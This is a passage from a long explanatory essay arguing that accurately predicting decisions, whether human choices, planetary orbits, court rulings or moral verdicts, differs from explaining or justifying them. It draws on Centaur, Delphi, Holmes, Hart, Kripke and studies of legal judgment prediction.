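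Zambrano concludes that the judge's identity affects the outcome. If he is right, a model that uses the judge's name has found a real cause of the decision, though the judge's identity is no reason to send a child to live with one parent rather than the other. But judges in different courts may see different kinds of families, which could produce some of the same pattern. Children also went to live with their mother in 67.3 per cent of the rulings overall, and a judge who ruled that way almost every time would be very easy to predict. The 92.85 per cent figure comes from the top of the range.

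### A model of human choices

Psychologists face the same problem more directly, because many of them want to predict behaviour mainly to explain it. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model that predicts what people will choose in psychological experiments. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, all written out as text. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and many other topics. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

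The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They measured the average loss, −ln *p*, on people's actual choices. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56. Centaur thus typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.57 for the psychologists' models. It did better than those models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

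A model could use shortcuts to predict how new participants behave in familiar experiments, so Binz and colleagues also changed the experiments. In one well-known task in Psych-101, people send spaceships to planets in search of treasure. On a version with magic carpets instead of spaceships, which was not in the training data, Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a psychological model. Another new task offered three options, while the closest task in the training data offered two. Centaur's loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for a psychological model fitted to the two-option task and 1.10 for random guessing. Centaur also did better than plain Llama in logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, and still performed well in six other kinds of experiment, including one on moral decisions.

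The researchers also checked that Centaur did not simply predict any sequence of choices. In a set of economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64 per cent of the time but an artificial player only 35 per cent. People in this experiment have similar trouble predicting the artificial player.

These tests are harder than those used for most decision predictors, though some of the changes were mild. The carpet story has the same underlying structure as the spaceship story. Psych-101 contained no three-option tasks of this kind, but it did contain some with more than three options.

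Critics mainly dispute what the results mean. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a reply to the original paper, praises the dataset but makes three complaints. First, Centaur did not undergo severe tests, so it is unclear whether it reproduces the particular effects that psychologists use to tell one theory from another. Second, the model lacks the basic limits of a human mind, so it behaves in wildly implausible ways when someone makes simple changes to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. Memory is one such limit, since a person forgets the early rounds of a long session while Centaur's input contains the complete record. Third, "Successful prediction does not imply successful explanation", an objection that would stand even if Centaur behaved just like a person under all these changes.

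*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a related argument against treating matching behaviour as a sign of matching mechanisms. The title of another preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, states a more specific suspicion. Such a shortcut could arise because people are fairly consistent, so their earlier choices in a session help to predict later ones. A model could use this regularity while relying little on the task itself. One way to check would be to replace the instructions with "always choose the option on the left". A person would follow the new instruction, but a model that mainly continued the usual pattern of choices would not.

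Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct answer. They had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an article about a later study that disputed their findings. Their best defence is in the original paper, where they do not claim that Centaur is already a theory. They call turning it into one the next step, and they include an example of how a black box could help.

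In this example, participants chose between two products that four experts had rated, and some experts were more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to describe what the participants were doing. In its description, people picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula missed, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A new formula that took a weighted average of the two strategies scored 71.7, which is as good as Centaur, and it is simple enough to read.

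This answers part of the third complaint. Centaur showed how much predictable behaviour the first explanation had left out and in which cases to look for it, but the explanation itself is the formula, which people wrote and can argue about. This is a single example with fewer than 100 participants, and it gives little evidence of whether the method would work where no short formula fits.

### Orbits without gravity

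With human choices, nobody knows the true theory, so it is hard to prove that a model has missed it. With planets we do know it, at least to a very good approximation. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which predicts the planet's position very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

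where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also applies to tides and falling apples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet does not move.

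They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its position. If it had been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. For our solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They also trained it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its outputs. Over five samples of those outputs, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance.

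Vafa and colleagues checked whether the network had failed because the task was impossible. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions. They therefore gave the network two of the true forces from every system in the test, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. They then gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained it on the same examples. The search program recovered Newton's law from this method's outputs all five times. The method had an easier job, because it did not have to infer anything from a sequence of positions, but its success shows that the examples contained enough information.

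The same paper describes a similar result with the board game Othello. Several networks trained on lists of moves chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its reconstructed board were frequently the same as on the real one. This suggests that such networks learn roughly as much about the board as they need to choose legal moves, which was all their original training required.

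The failure does not show that a network of this type can't represent Newtonian forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of it to the way the positions were encoded. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network plain coordinates with a little random noise, then varied how many past positions it received.

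With 100 past positions, the measurements of the ellipse could be recovered from the network's internal values almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, the force could be recovered more accurately (about 0.999) than the measurements of the ellipse.

The network that was given more past positions, which worked like Kepler, also predicted better. Fitting a curve through many points evens out the noise, while calculating a force from the last two positions does not. Anyone who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore have rejected the one that represented the force. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation and did not test it. Their method also shows only that the force can be calculated from the network's internal values, not that the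 network uses it.

Kepler's ellipses are a true regularity rather than a shortcut like a giveaway phrase, and they predict well where Mars will be next year. But they fail when a spacecraft fires its engine or a second star passes close by, while Newton's law still works with the new forces added. Much of the difference between predicting and explaining in science is that an explanation still holds when conditions change in these ways. An explanation also answers questions beyond those the original data covered.

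### Changing the conditions

An ordinary test set can't show whether a model uses the proper reason for a decision or an irrelevant cue that usually agrees with it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reason settles every case and the cue agrees with it in 95 cases out of 100. A model that uses the reason is right 100 per cent of the time, and a model that uses the cue is right 95 per cent of the time, so both look excellent. If a coin toss decides whether the cue is present in each test case, the first model still scores 100 per cent, but the second falls to about 50. A larger ordinary test set would only measure the 95 per cent more precisely, because the cue works there just as it did in training.

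Unlike ordinary accuracy, good performance under changed conditions is therefore evidence about what a model relies on. But it rules out only the cues that the change disrupted. Swapping spaceships for carpets does not affect a model that predicts people's choices from their earlier choices. Researchers have to suspect a particular shortcut before they can design a test that disrupts it, and this is much easier with a model they can read. As the human rights documents showed, a fall in performance is also ambiguous unless the change leaves all the relevant information in place.

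The tester also has to know the right answers under the new conditions. A physicist can calculate them. A hospital could have learned the true risk for asthma patients only by withholding intensive care from some of them, which no doctor would agree to. Existing medical knowledge exposed the rule instead. For the tribunal, a researcher could edit a summary so that a late claim arrives on time and see whether the output changes. But no tribunal has ruled on the edited case, so a lawyer would have to supply the answer, and the test would measure how well the model agrees with that lawyer's view of the law.

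## Why does predicting a decision not settle what ought to be decided?

Imagine a program with none of the faults described so far. It uses only documents that exist before the hearing, it relies on no giveaway phrases, and its output matches the tribunal's ruling every time, even in unusual cases. If its output for the employee's claim is "lose", she will lose. One famous American judge defined law in a way that would make this output a correct statement of what the law is.

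### Holmes and the bad man

Oliver Wendell Holmes was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts when he gave his speech *The Path of the Law* at Boston University's law school in January 1897. He began with why people pay lawyers. Courts can call on the whole power of the state, and people want to know when they risk facing it. Holmes recommended looking at law as a bad man would, who doesn't care about ethics but wants to avoid jail and damages, and so needs to know what the courts are likely to do. Holmes defined law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing grander.

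On this definition, "the employer broke the law" means roughly that a tribunal would rule against him if someone brought a claim. A perfect decision predictor would then be a complete guide to the law, but not to morality, which Holmes wanted lawyers to keep separate from law.

A lawyer can forecast what a judge will do, but Holmes's definition of law as a prediction of what courts will do doesn't help the judge decide. When she asks what the law requires, she is, by that definition, asking what she is going to do, and any ruling she makes will fit a forecast of that ruling.

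The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart developed this objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He argued that a judge who punishes an offender takes the rule as her guide and the breach of it as her reason for punishing, and is not forecasting her own behaviour. Hart also pointed out that people can have obligations nobody will enforce. Suppose a man has to report for military service but has fled the country, so no court will punish him. If "he has an obligation" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that he has an obligation but will escape punishment, yet people often say such things and make sense.

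Hart argued that the highest court can be wrong about the law even though nobody can overrule it, and he compared the court to the scorer in a game. In an ordinary game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the players also know the rule he is applying, so they can see when he has made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with an invented game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. Players of that game could predict the score but never dispute it. Holmes's definition makes law resemble scorer's discretion. Hart accepted that an ordinary game would become scorer's discretion if scorers ignored the rule often enough, so he did not claim that courts can be wrong about everything indefinitely.

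### Habits and rules

Hart had to explain what a rule is, if it is not a forecast. *Attitude and the Normativity of Law* (Kaplan, 2017) uses cereal to illustrate the difference between a rule and a regularity. Most people eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Someone who pours orange juice on it is unusual, but someone who scoops it up by hand is doing something that others regard as wrong. Using milk is only a regularity, while using a spoon is a rule of table manners.

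In *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, Shapiro (2006) lists three differences that Hart saw between a habit and a social rule. People criticise those who break a rule, regard that criticism as legitimate, and treat the rule as a common standard, whereas a group can have a habit without noticing it. Hart said that people who accept a pattern of behaviour as a standard take the internal point of view. They follow the rule, criticise people who break it, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong".

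Hart therefore distinguished internal statements from external ones. "You ought to take off your hat in church" is an internal statement, which normally expresses acceptance of the rule. "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church" is an external statement, which an atheist could make without accepting the rule. The output "lose", read as a forecast, is also an external statement. The employer's barrister makes an internal statement when she argues that the tribunal ought to dismiss the claim because it arrived late.

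A model trained only on videos of breakfasts could predict equally well that people will use milk and that they will use a spoon, but its output wouldn't show which of these was a rule. Training it on people's complaints as well would help, because it could then predict that they will object to eating by hand. But this would still be a prediction about what people regard as wrong, and would leave open whether anyone should use a spoon.

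Holmes has a good reply to some of this. He was talking about clients, and a client who might lose her savings, like the dismissed employee, needs a forecast. Shapiro answers that the bad man's view of the law is real but is only one of several that people take. Hart asked why legal theory should ignore the "puzzled man", who is willing to do what the law requires if somebody tells him what that is. An employer who wants to treat his staff lawfully does not find out what the law requires by learning that 97 per cent of such dismissals never reach a tribunal.

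The bad man also depends on other people not being like him. According to Hart, everyone in a society may accept its legal rules, but at least the officials must accept them for there to be a legal system. A court's rulings are predictable partly because judges try to apply the rules. Holmes's account describes legal advice well, but it leaves out what the judges are doing.

Kaplan points out that Hart's own account does not explain how people's belief that a rule gives them reasons can make it true that it does. Hart allowed that people may accept a rule from self-interest or tradition without thinking it morally good, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect her pay. Kaplan's solution is to use "normativity" in a weaker sense. On his reading, accepting a rule means treating it as a source of reasons for action, which does not require believing that there are good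 reasons to have the rule. He argues that this attitude, unlike mere habit, is enough to explain the sense in which law is normative.

If Kaplan is right, "ought" has at least two meanings in a courtroom, one set by the law and one by morality, and the two can differ widely. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Holmes wrote the opinion in which the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman, Carrie Buck, against her will. A lawyer who predicted that ruling would have been correct, but the prediction would not have settled whether the Constitution allowed the operation or whether it was morally right to perform it.

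### Addition and quaddition

Saul Kripke found in arithmetic the same gap that exists in law between predicting an answer and knowing the correct one. This suggests that the gap does not arise only because legal rules contain vague words and serve disputed purposes. His book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an argument drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, though Kripke did not claim that Wittgenstein would have put it this way.

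Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit of this kind, because nobody has done infinitely many sums.) She now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that this is wrong if she wants to use "plus" as she did before. In the past, he claims, she meant quaddition, which Kripke defined as follows:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57,

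*x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise.

Her earlier sums all fit this definition. She once added 20 and 30 and got 50, which quaddition also gives, but for 68 and 57 quaddition gives 5. The sceptic's claim is absurd, but it is hard to say which fact about her makes it false. Her past answers don't refute it, because they match both functions. She may remember learning to add by combining two heaps of stones and counting them, but the sceptic can say that by "count" she meant some other procedure that agrees with counting only for small heaps.

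Kripke raised several objections to the view that her dispositions determine what she meant by "plus", including her disposition to say 125 if someone had asked her last week. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though they have a sum. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she tends to forget to carry. She adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes down the 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5 to get 11, and answers 115. If what she means by "plus" is whatever function matches her dispositions, then 115 is the correct value of that function, and she has never made a mistake in adding. To say that she adds badly, we need a standard that does not come from what she is disposed to say.

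Kripke's last and most general objection is that her disposition determines only what she will answer, while what she meant by "plus" has to determine what she should answer if she wants to be consistent with that meaning.

These objections also apply to a trained model. A model trained on her sums below 57 could fit addition or quaddition equally well, just as we could not separate late claims from claims without a lawyer in the tribunal's records when the two always occurred together. One larger sum would be enough to rule out quaddition. But even a model trained on every answer she would ever give would reproduce her mistakes. It would predict her answers with 100 per cent accuracy and still output 115 for 68 + 57, when the correct sum is 125. A perfect predictor of the dermatologist's diagnoses would likewise repeat her 10 mistakes about moles.

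Some philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, deny that meaning involves an "ought". They accept that 125 is the correct answer, but they think that whether the woman ought to give it depends on other things, such as whether she wants to tell the truth. This weakens Kripke's last objection but not the one about mistakes, which relies only on a difference between the correct answer and the answer she would give. Judges also have a duty to decide correctly, so there is an "ought" in a courtroom even if it doesn't come from meaning.

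Kripke concludes that we say someone has learned to add when her answers agree with ours often enough, and that we correct her when they don't. But he explicitly denied that the correct answer is simply the one nearly everyone would give. He thought that view was just a dispositional theory about a group, open to at least some of the same criticisms as one about an individual. Likewise, the correct ruling need not be the one most judges would give, because a whole profession can share a bad habit.

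### A missing premise

The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a more general version of the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality would describe what is the case and then suddenly start saying what ought to be, without explaining how the second followed from the first. We can set out the employee's case in the same way.

1. Tribunals have rejected every earlier claim like hers.
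2. The tribunal will reject hers.
3. Therefore, the tribunal ought to reject hers.

The third statement does not follow from the first two. It would follow if we added that the earlier rulings were right and that tribunals ought to treat like cases alike, but we cannot establish that the earlier rulings were right by counting them.

Under English law, an employment tribunal must follow the legal reasoning in Employment Appeal Tribunal decisions, whatever share of claimants won or lost. It does not have to follow other employment tribunals. One appeal ruling can therefore outweigh a thousand tribunal rulings that went the other way, but a model fitted to outcomes would give most weight to the thousand.

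Philosophers have disputed whether Hume was right that facts alone cannot imply an "ought". In 1960 Arthur Prior offered a deliberately silly counterexample. From "tea-drinking is common in England" it follows logically that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks. But it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone, so the example is little help to anyone who wants to derive moral advice from facts.

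John Searle gave a more serious example in 1964. Jones says, "I promise to pay you five dollars." By saying this he makes a promise, so he is under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Searle argued that each step follows from the one before once we understand what promising is. A common reply is that the argument persuades only people who already accept the practice of promising. An anthropologist could report that Jones is under an obligation by the rules of his society without agreeing that he ought to pay. Such a report would be an external statement in Hart's sense.

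Even if Searle is right, his argument does not show that predicting a decision can justify it. He derives what Jones ought to do from Jones's promise, not from a forecast of whether Jones will pay. Similarly, the employee's late filing, together with the law on deadlines, may show that the tribunal ought to dismiss her claim, but the fact that the tribunal will dismiss it is not a further reason to do so.

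### The answers of an ideal judge

Defenders of dispositional accounts reply that the right answer is the one the woman who forgets to carry would give under ideal conditions, when she is rested and attentive and has plenty of time. David Lewis similarly proposed in 1989 that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which include imagining it fully and vividly. In a legal version, the right ruling would be the one that an unbiased and fully informed judge would give.

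If a theory of this kind is true, then predicting the ideal judge's decision would settle what ought to be decided. So the argument against prediction applies only to predictions of what actual people and courts decide, and it does not rule out every link between "ought" and what somebody would say.

Kripke doubted that anyone could describe the ideal conditions properly. If we describe them without mentioning correct answers, for example by giving the woman a larger brain and a longer life, nobody knows what she would say, and the larger brain might drive her mad. Defining them as conditions in which she makes no mistakes requires us to know already what counts as a mistake. Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that her dispositions go beyond her first answer. She is also disposed to check her work and to withdraw 115 when somebody points out the missing 1. This explains how a person can be wrong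 by her own standards, although people sometimes check badly or let others talk them out of a correct answer.

Training a model to predict ideal rulings would also be difficult in practice, because tribunals decide cases when judges are busy and claimants often have no lawyer. A researcher would have to pick out the good rulings from the record, and she would need to know some law to do that.

John Rawls faced a similar problem in ethics. In a 1951 article, he proposed that philosophers look for principles that would account for people's moral judgements, but only those of competent judges, who were reasonable, well informed and sympathetic to the people involved. He included only the judgements they felt sure of after careful thought about a case in which they had nothing to gain or lose.

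### The legal singularity

Benjamin Alarie is a law professor at the University of Toronto and a founder of Blue J, which sells software for predicting tax rulings. In 2016 he borrowed Holmes's title for an article about what he called the legal singularity. He expects more data and better methods to eventually make legal uncertainty obsolete. People might still disagree about what happened, but once they agreed on the facts, the legal consequences would be clear to everyone. He and Abdi Aidid later developed the idea in *The Legal Singularity* (2023).

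This would give Holmes's client everything she wanted. The employee would not have to spend her savings to find out whether she had a case, and her employer could have checked the law before dismissing her.

A court's decision can be predictable and still be wrong. If tribunals always ruled against trade union members, their decisions would be easy to predict but unjust every time. The subtitle of Alarie and Aidid's book makes the further claim that artificial intelligence can make law "radically better". To defend it, they need a standard for judging the law that does not come from forecasts of what courts do.

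A program could also become near-perfect at predicting rulings merely because judges follow it. Suppose it matches 80 of 100 rulings by judges who have not seen its output. If the judges then see the output and adopt it in half of the 20 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the program matches 90 rulings, although nobody has improved it. If they always followed it, it would match all 100, however bad it was. The law would then be perfectly certain, but only because the program's output decided every case, as the scorer's rulings decide the score in a game of scorer's discretion.

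If everyone could predict how a court would rule, fewer disputes would reach one. There would then be fewer new rulings to learn from when Parliament changed a statute or a new kind of work appeared. Someone would have to interpret the law in these new situations, and old outcomes would be a poor guide.

### Delphi's moral verdicts

Courts publish their decisions and have the authority to make them. Moral judgements have no such official source, so it is less clear what a model that predicts them has learned. The best-known example is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington put online in 2021. Users typed in a situation and got a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". An updated version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that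 the public demonstration had received more than four million queries.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results. The researchers took a language model of 11 billion parameters that already had extra training in common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements from their Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines four existing datasets. The people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

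People made fewer than 1.7 million separate judgements, because the researchers used software to produce variations. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the second as a statement to disagree with. About 478,000 of the items are statements to agree or disagree with. The other 1.2 million or so describe situations, many of which the researchers made by combining an action with a context.

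Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of items kept out of training. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples. GPT-3, an older model, scored 60.2 per cent without examples and 82.8 per cent with them. When the researchers calculated accuracy automatically, they counted "good" and "up to the individual" as the same answer, so this measure mainly shows whether Delphi can separate what people condemn from what they don't.

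Delphi also handled changes of context. Its output was "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing a bear to please a child. The researchers wrote 259 such situations by adding details to simple actions. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's judgements, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5 per cent of cases.

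The preprint states that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment 92.8% of the time". The journal article describes the same figure as a match with crowdworkers' labels, which is better because the preprint's wording treats a prediction of what people will judge as a correct moral judgement. Bex and Prakken warned about the same confusion with court decisions.

In another test, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, or about 105. When the researchers changed the wording to "poor people *should* have the right to own property", the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, or about 16. Part of the difference could arise because "have the right" can describe either the law people live under or what is due to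 them.

Jiang and colleagues counted every disagreement in this test as evidence of bias. They took this standard from the Universal Declaration. It could not have come from the crowdworkers, because the test was meant to find where patterns in their judgements had led the model into error. Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid version with ten general moral principles, such as "do not kill". The hybrid did 3.7 per cent better on morally charged trick questions, but its accuracy on the Norm Bank fell by 2.0 per cent. If matching the crowd were all that mattered, that fall would have been a reason to reject the hybrid.

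### Does a predicted verdict prescribe?

Zeerak Talat, Hagen Blix and several colleagues criticised Delphi in the year it appeared, and in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022) they extended the criticism to any model that generates moral judgements. They grant for the sake of argument that Delphi's training data represents people's judgements well, in which case its output would at most resemble a poll of that population at that time. They argue that any program that outputs moral judgements, including Delphi, is still prescriptive rather than descriptive, whatever its makers intended, because a moral judgement tells people how things ought to be.

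Some critics object to treating the average judgement as the right one. When people at a famous contest guessed the weight of an ox, their average guess was very close, but anyone could check it with a scale, which isn't possible for a moral judgement. Many people once defended slavery, and prejudice against Roma people is still common in parts of Europe, so an accurate model of majority opinion could reproduce either view. People change such opinions by arguing with each other, and a user cannot argue with a verdict of two or three words. The phrase "unsafe at any accuracy" sums up the critics' view that better prediction would not help.

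Jiang and colleagues reply that they designed Delphi to predict judgements and do not claim that it finds moral truth. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, and say that they do not necessarily endorse those judgements. They also write that Delphi "certainly is not ready" to be an authority on everyday decisions. They agree that prejudice in the data is a problem. Rawls later argued that general principles of justice and people's judgements about cases should correct each other, and the hybrid version of Delphi is a first attempt at this.

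The comparison with Rawls's 1951 article is only partly convincing. Rawls wanted judgements from people who met his conditions for competence and had thought carefully about the case, whereas the Norm Bank contains quick judgements from whoever accepted the work.

In Hart's terms, "It's wrong" has the form of an internal statement, but Delphi's makers intend it as an external one, something like "most of our crowdworkers would call this wrong". If the program displayed that longer sentence, users would be less likely to mistake it for advice. Talat and colleagues go too far in claiming that a moral verdict is prescriptive in every context, because a historian can use the same words to illustrate what people in the 1950s would have said. But Delphi's makers report that others have used it to steer programs in text-based games away from harmful actions, and they used it themselves to select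 morally better sentences for stories. In those uses the verdict determines what happens next, so it works as a standard even though the makers describe it as a prediction.

### Asking a model both questions

Two studies from 2026 tested whether general-purpose language models give different answers when asked what people will do and what they should do. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help write 697 scenarios for *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*. Each scenario described two people with identical qualifications who differed in characteristics such as race, gender, age or social class. The researchers asked six models who was *likely* to get the job, the flat or the better treatment, and separately who *should* get it.

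They counted how often each model gave the two people the same outcome, then subtracted the rate for the "likely" question from the rate for the "should" question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, 0.55. It treated the two people equally in 79 per cent of its answers about what should happen, but in about 24 per cent of those about what was likely. When it predicted a difference, it usually predicted that the person from the more privileged group would do better, in line with evidence of real discrimination. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. It gave equal outcomes almost every time, even when asked who was likely to succeed.

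A low score does not necessarily indicate a fault, because a model may decline to guess who will face discrimination. The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. When the researchers removed single words such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified version of the prompt, a model's average score changed by as much as 0.46. In hiring and housing, the "should" question also told the models to choose one person, which discouraged equal answers. The average scores for these two areas were 0.00 and −0.07, compared with 0.68 for customer service. Reversing the order of the two people in the prompts showed that all six models tended to pick whoever came first when forced to choose.

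A high score shows that a model's output changes with the question, but not that either answer is right. The score does not measure whether the predictions are accurate, and the researchers chose equal treatment as the standard for the "should" question. They took this standard from American discrimination law and acknowledge that some people would instead favour the disadvantaged candidate when qualifications are equal.

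The other study, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), used a dilemma about loyalty. In each of its 1,296 prompts, somebody witnessed a crime. The crime was fraud, burglary or assault, at four levels of seriousness, and the criminal ranged from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. Six models answered one of three questions about each situation: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?"

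On average, the models answered yes to the first and third questions more than 90 per cent of the time, but to the second only about half the time. In one scenario, the witness's best friend breaks into a house and steals valuable items. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it is right to report him, because he has committed a serious crime and others could come to harm. When asked whether people do report it, the model answered no, because loyalty may stop them.

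The study doesn't show that real people would report about half of these crimes. The researchers had four annotators judge whether someone *should* report the crime in 80 of the situations. They then compared these judgements with the models' predictions of what people *do*, and concluded that the two agreed well. In this check they confused what people should do with what people do, a distinction they keep in the rest of the study. Elsewhere they acknowledge that they can't say how accurately the models predict real behaviour.

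Someone can consistently think that people should report a burglary and expect that many of them won't. The paper nevertheless calls the difference between the models' predictions and their own decisions an inconsistency, and warns that it could make their advice seem detached from how people live. It makes a better point when it suggests that the models may give loyalty too little weight, since many cultures regard duties to family and friends as important. To show that they do, someone would have to argue that loyalty is sometimes a good reason to stay silent about a friend's crime, and not just give accurate figures on how many people stay silent.

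## What does an accurate predictor tell a judge?

A judge who accepts that a forecast can't settle what she ought to decide might still treat it as evidence of what her colleagues would do, and depart from it only for a good reason. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, recalls a Dutch judge who said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who deviated too often would have a problem. Prakken and his co-author Floris Bex think this idea rests on a mistake about probability.

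### Factors, metadata and text

In their 2021 paper on decision predictors, Bex and Prakken sort the programs into three kinds, according to what the model receives as input.

The first kind uses factors, which are legally relevant fact patterns that favour one side. In American trade secret disputes, factors include whether the information gave its owner a competitive advantage and whether the parties signed a non-disclosure agreement. Programs by Kevin Ashley and his doctoral students were up to 88 per cent accurate in 2003 and 92 per cent in 2009. But somebody had to read each case and mark its factors before the program could run, and that is already a form of legal interpretation.

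The second kind uses metadata, such as the type of case, its date and the lower court it came from. One such model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of United States Supreme Court decisions. Bex and Prakken's 2020 article gives a simplified version of the explanation it could produce, which no lawyer could use in a brief: the court will uphold the earlier ruling because it usually does so in economic cases when John Roberts is chief justice.

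The third kind uses the text of the case. Such models predicted between 75 and 80 per cent of European Court of Human Rights decisions correctly, and for one of them the phrase most strongly associated with a violation was "district prosecution office". The court finds a violation in about 76 per cent of its cases, so always answering "violation" would be about as accurate, but would never identify a case without a violation. Prakken also cites a survey in which 159 of 171 papers on predicting judgments needed the decision itself as input.

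### From a class of cases to one case

Suppose 80 per cent of a program's "lose" outputs were correct on the test set. This is its precision, which Bex and Prakken write as Pr(*X* | "*X*"), the probability of decision *X* given that the program predicted *X*. The judge wants to know what Bex and Prakken call the decision probability, which is how likely an arbitrary competent judge assigned to this particular case would be to decide *X*. Inferring the decision probability from the precision takes two steps, and each needs assumptions.

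The first step is to infer from a model's accuracy on the test set that it will be accurate on future cases. This inference holds only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the model was right on the test set for the right reasons. These assumptions often fail. When researchers trained a model of the European court only on cases older than those it had to predict, its accuracy fell to between 58 and 68 per cent, depending on how recent the training cases were.

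The second step goes from future cases in general to the case before the judge. In Prakken's example, 98 per cent of Italians eat pasta at least once a week, and Claudia is Italian. If we know nothing else about her, 98 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the probability that she does too, but not if we learn that she is allergic to pasta. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem: every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and the frequency in one class is a good guide only if nothing else we know about the case matters. A judge who has read the file always knows more about the case than the program's output.

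A program might make 100 predictions, 60 in clear cases and 40 in hard ones, and get all the clear cases right but only 20 of the hard ones. Its overall precision is 80 per cent, but a judge who can see that her case is hard should expect the prediction to be right only 50 per cent of the time. If she can see that her case is clear, she should trust the prediction completely, but she probably didn't need it. The program doesn't indicate which kind of case she has, so she has to study the case as she would have done anyway, and Bex and Prakken conclude that she may as well ignore the prediction. Under the Dutch judge's rule, she would have to explain why she disagreed with it, even in a hard case, where it is right only half the time.

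Real litigation has a similar pattern. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 American states. Each time somebody filed a document, their model estimated the chances of a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement, using only what was on the record by then. They tested it on cases that began later than the ones it was trained on. It was right for 61 per cent of documents, while always predicting a settlement would have been right for 45 per cent. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 per cent, it was right 97 per cent of the time for wins and 95 per cent for losses, but only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. In the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time.

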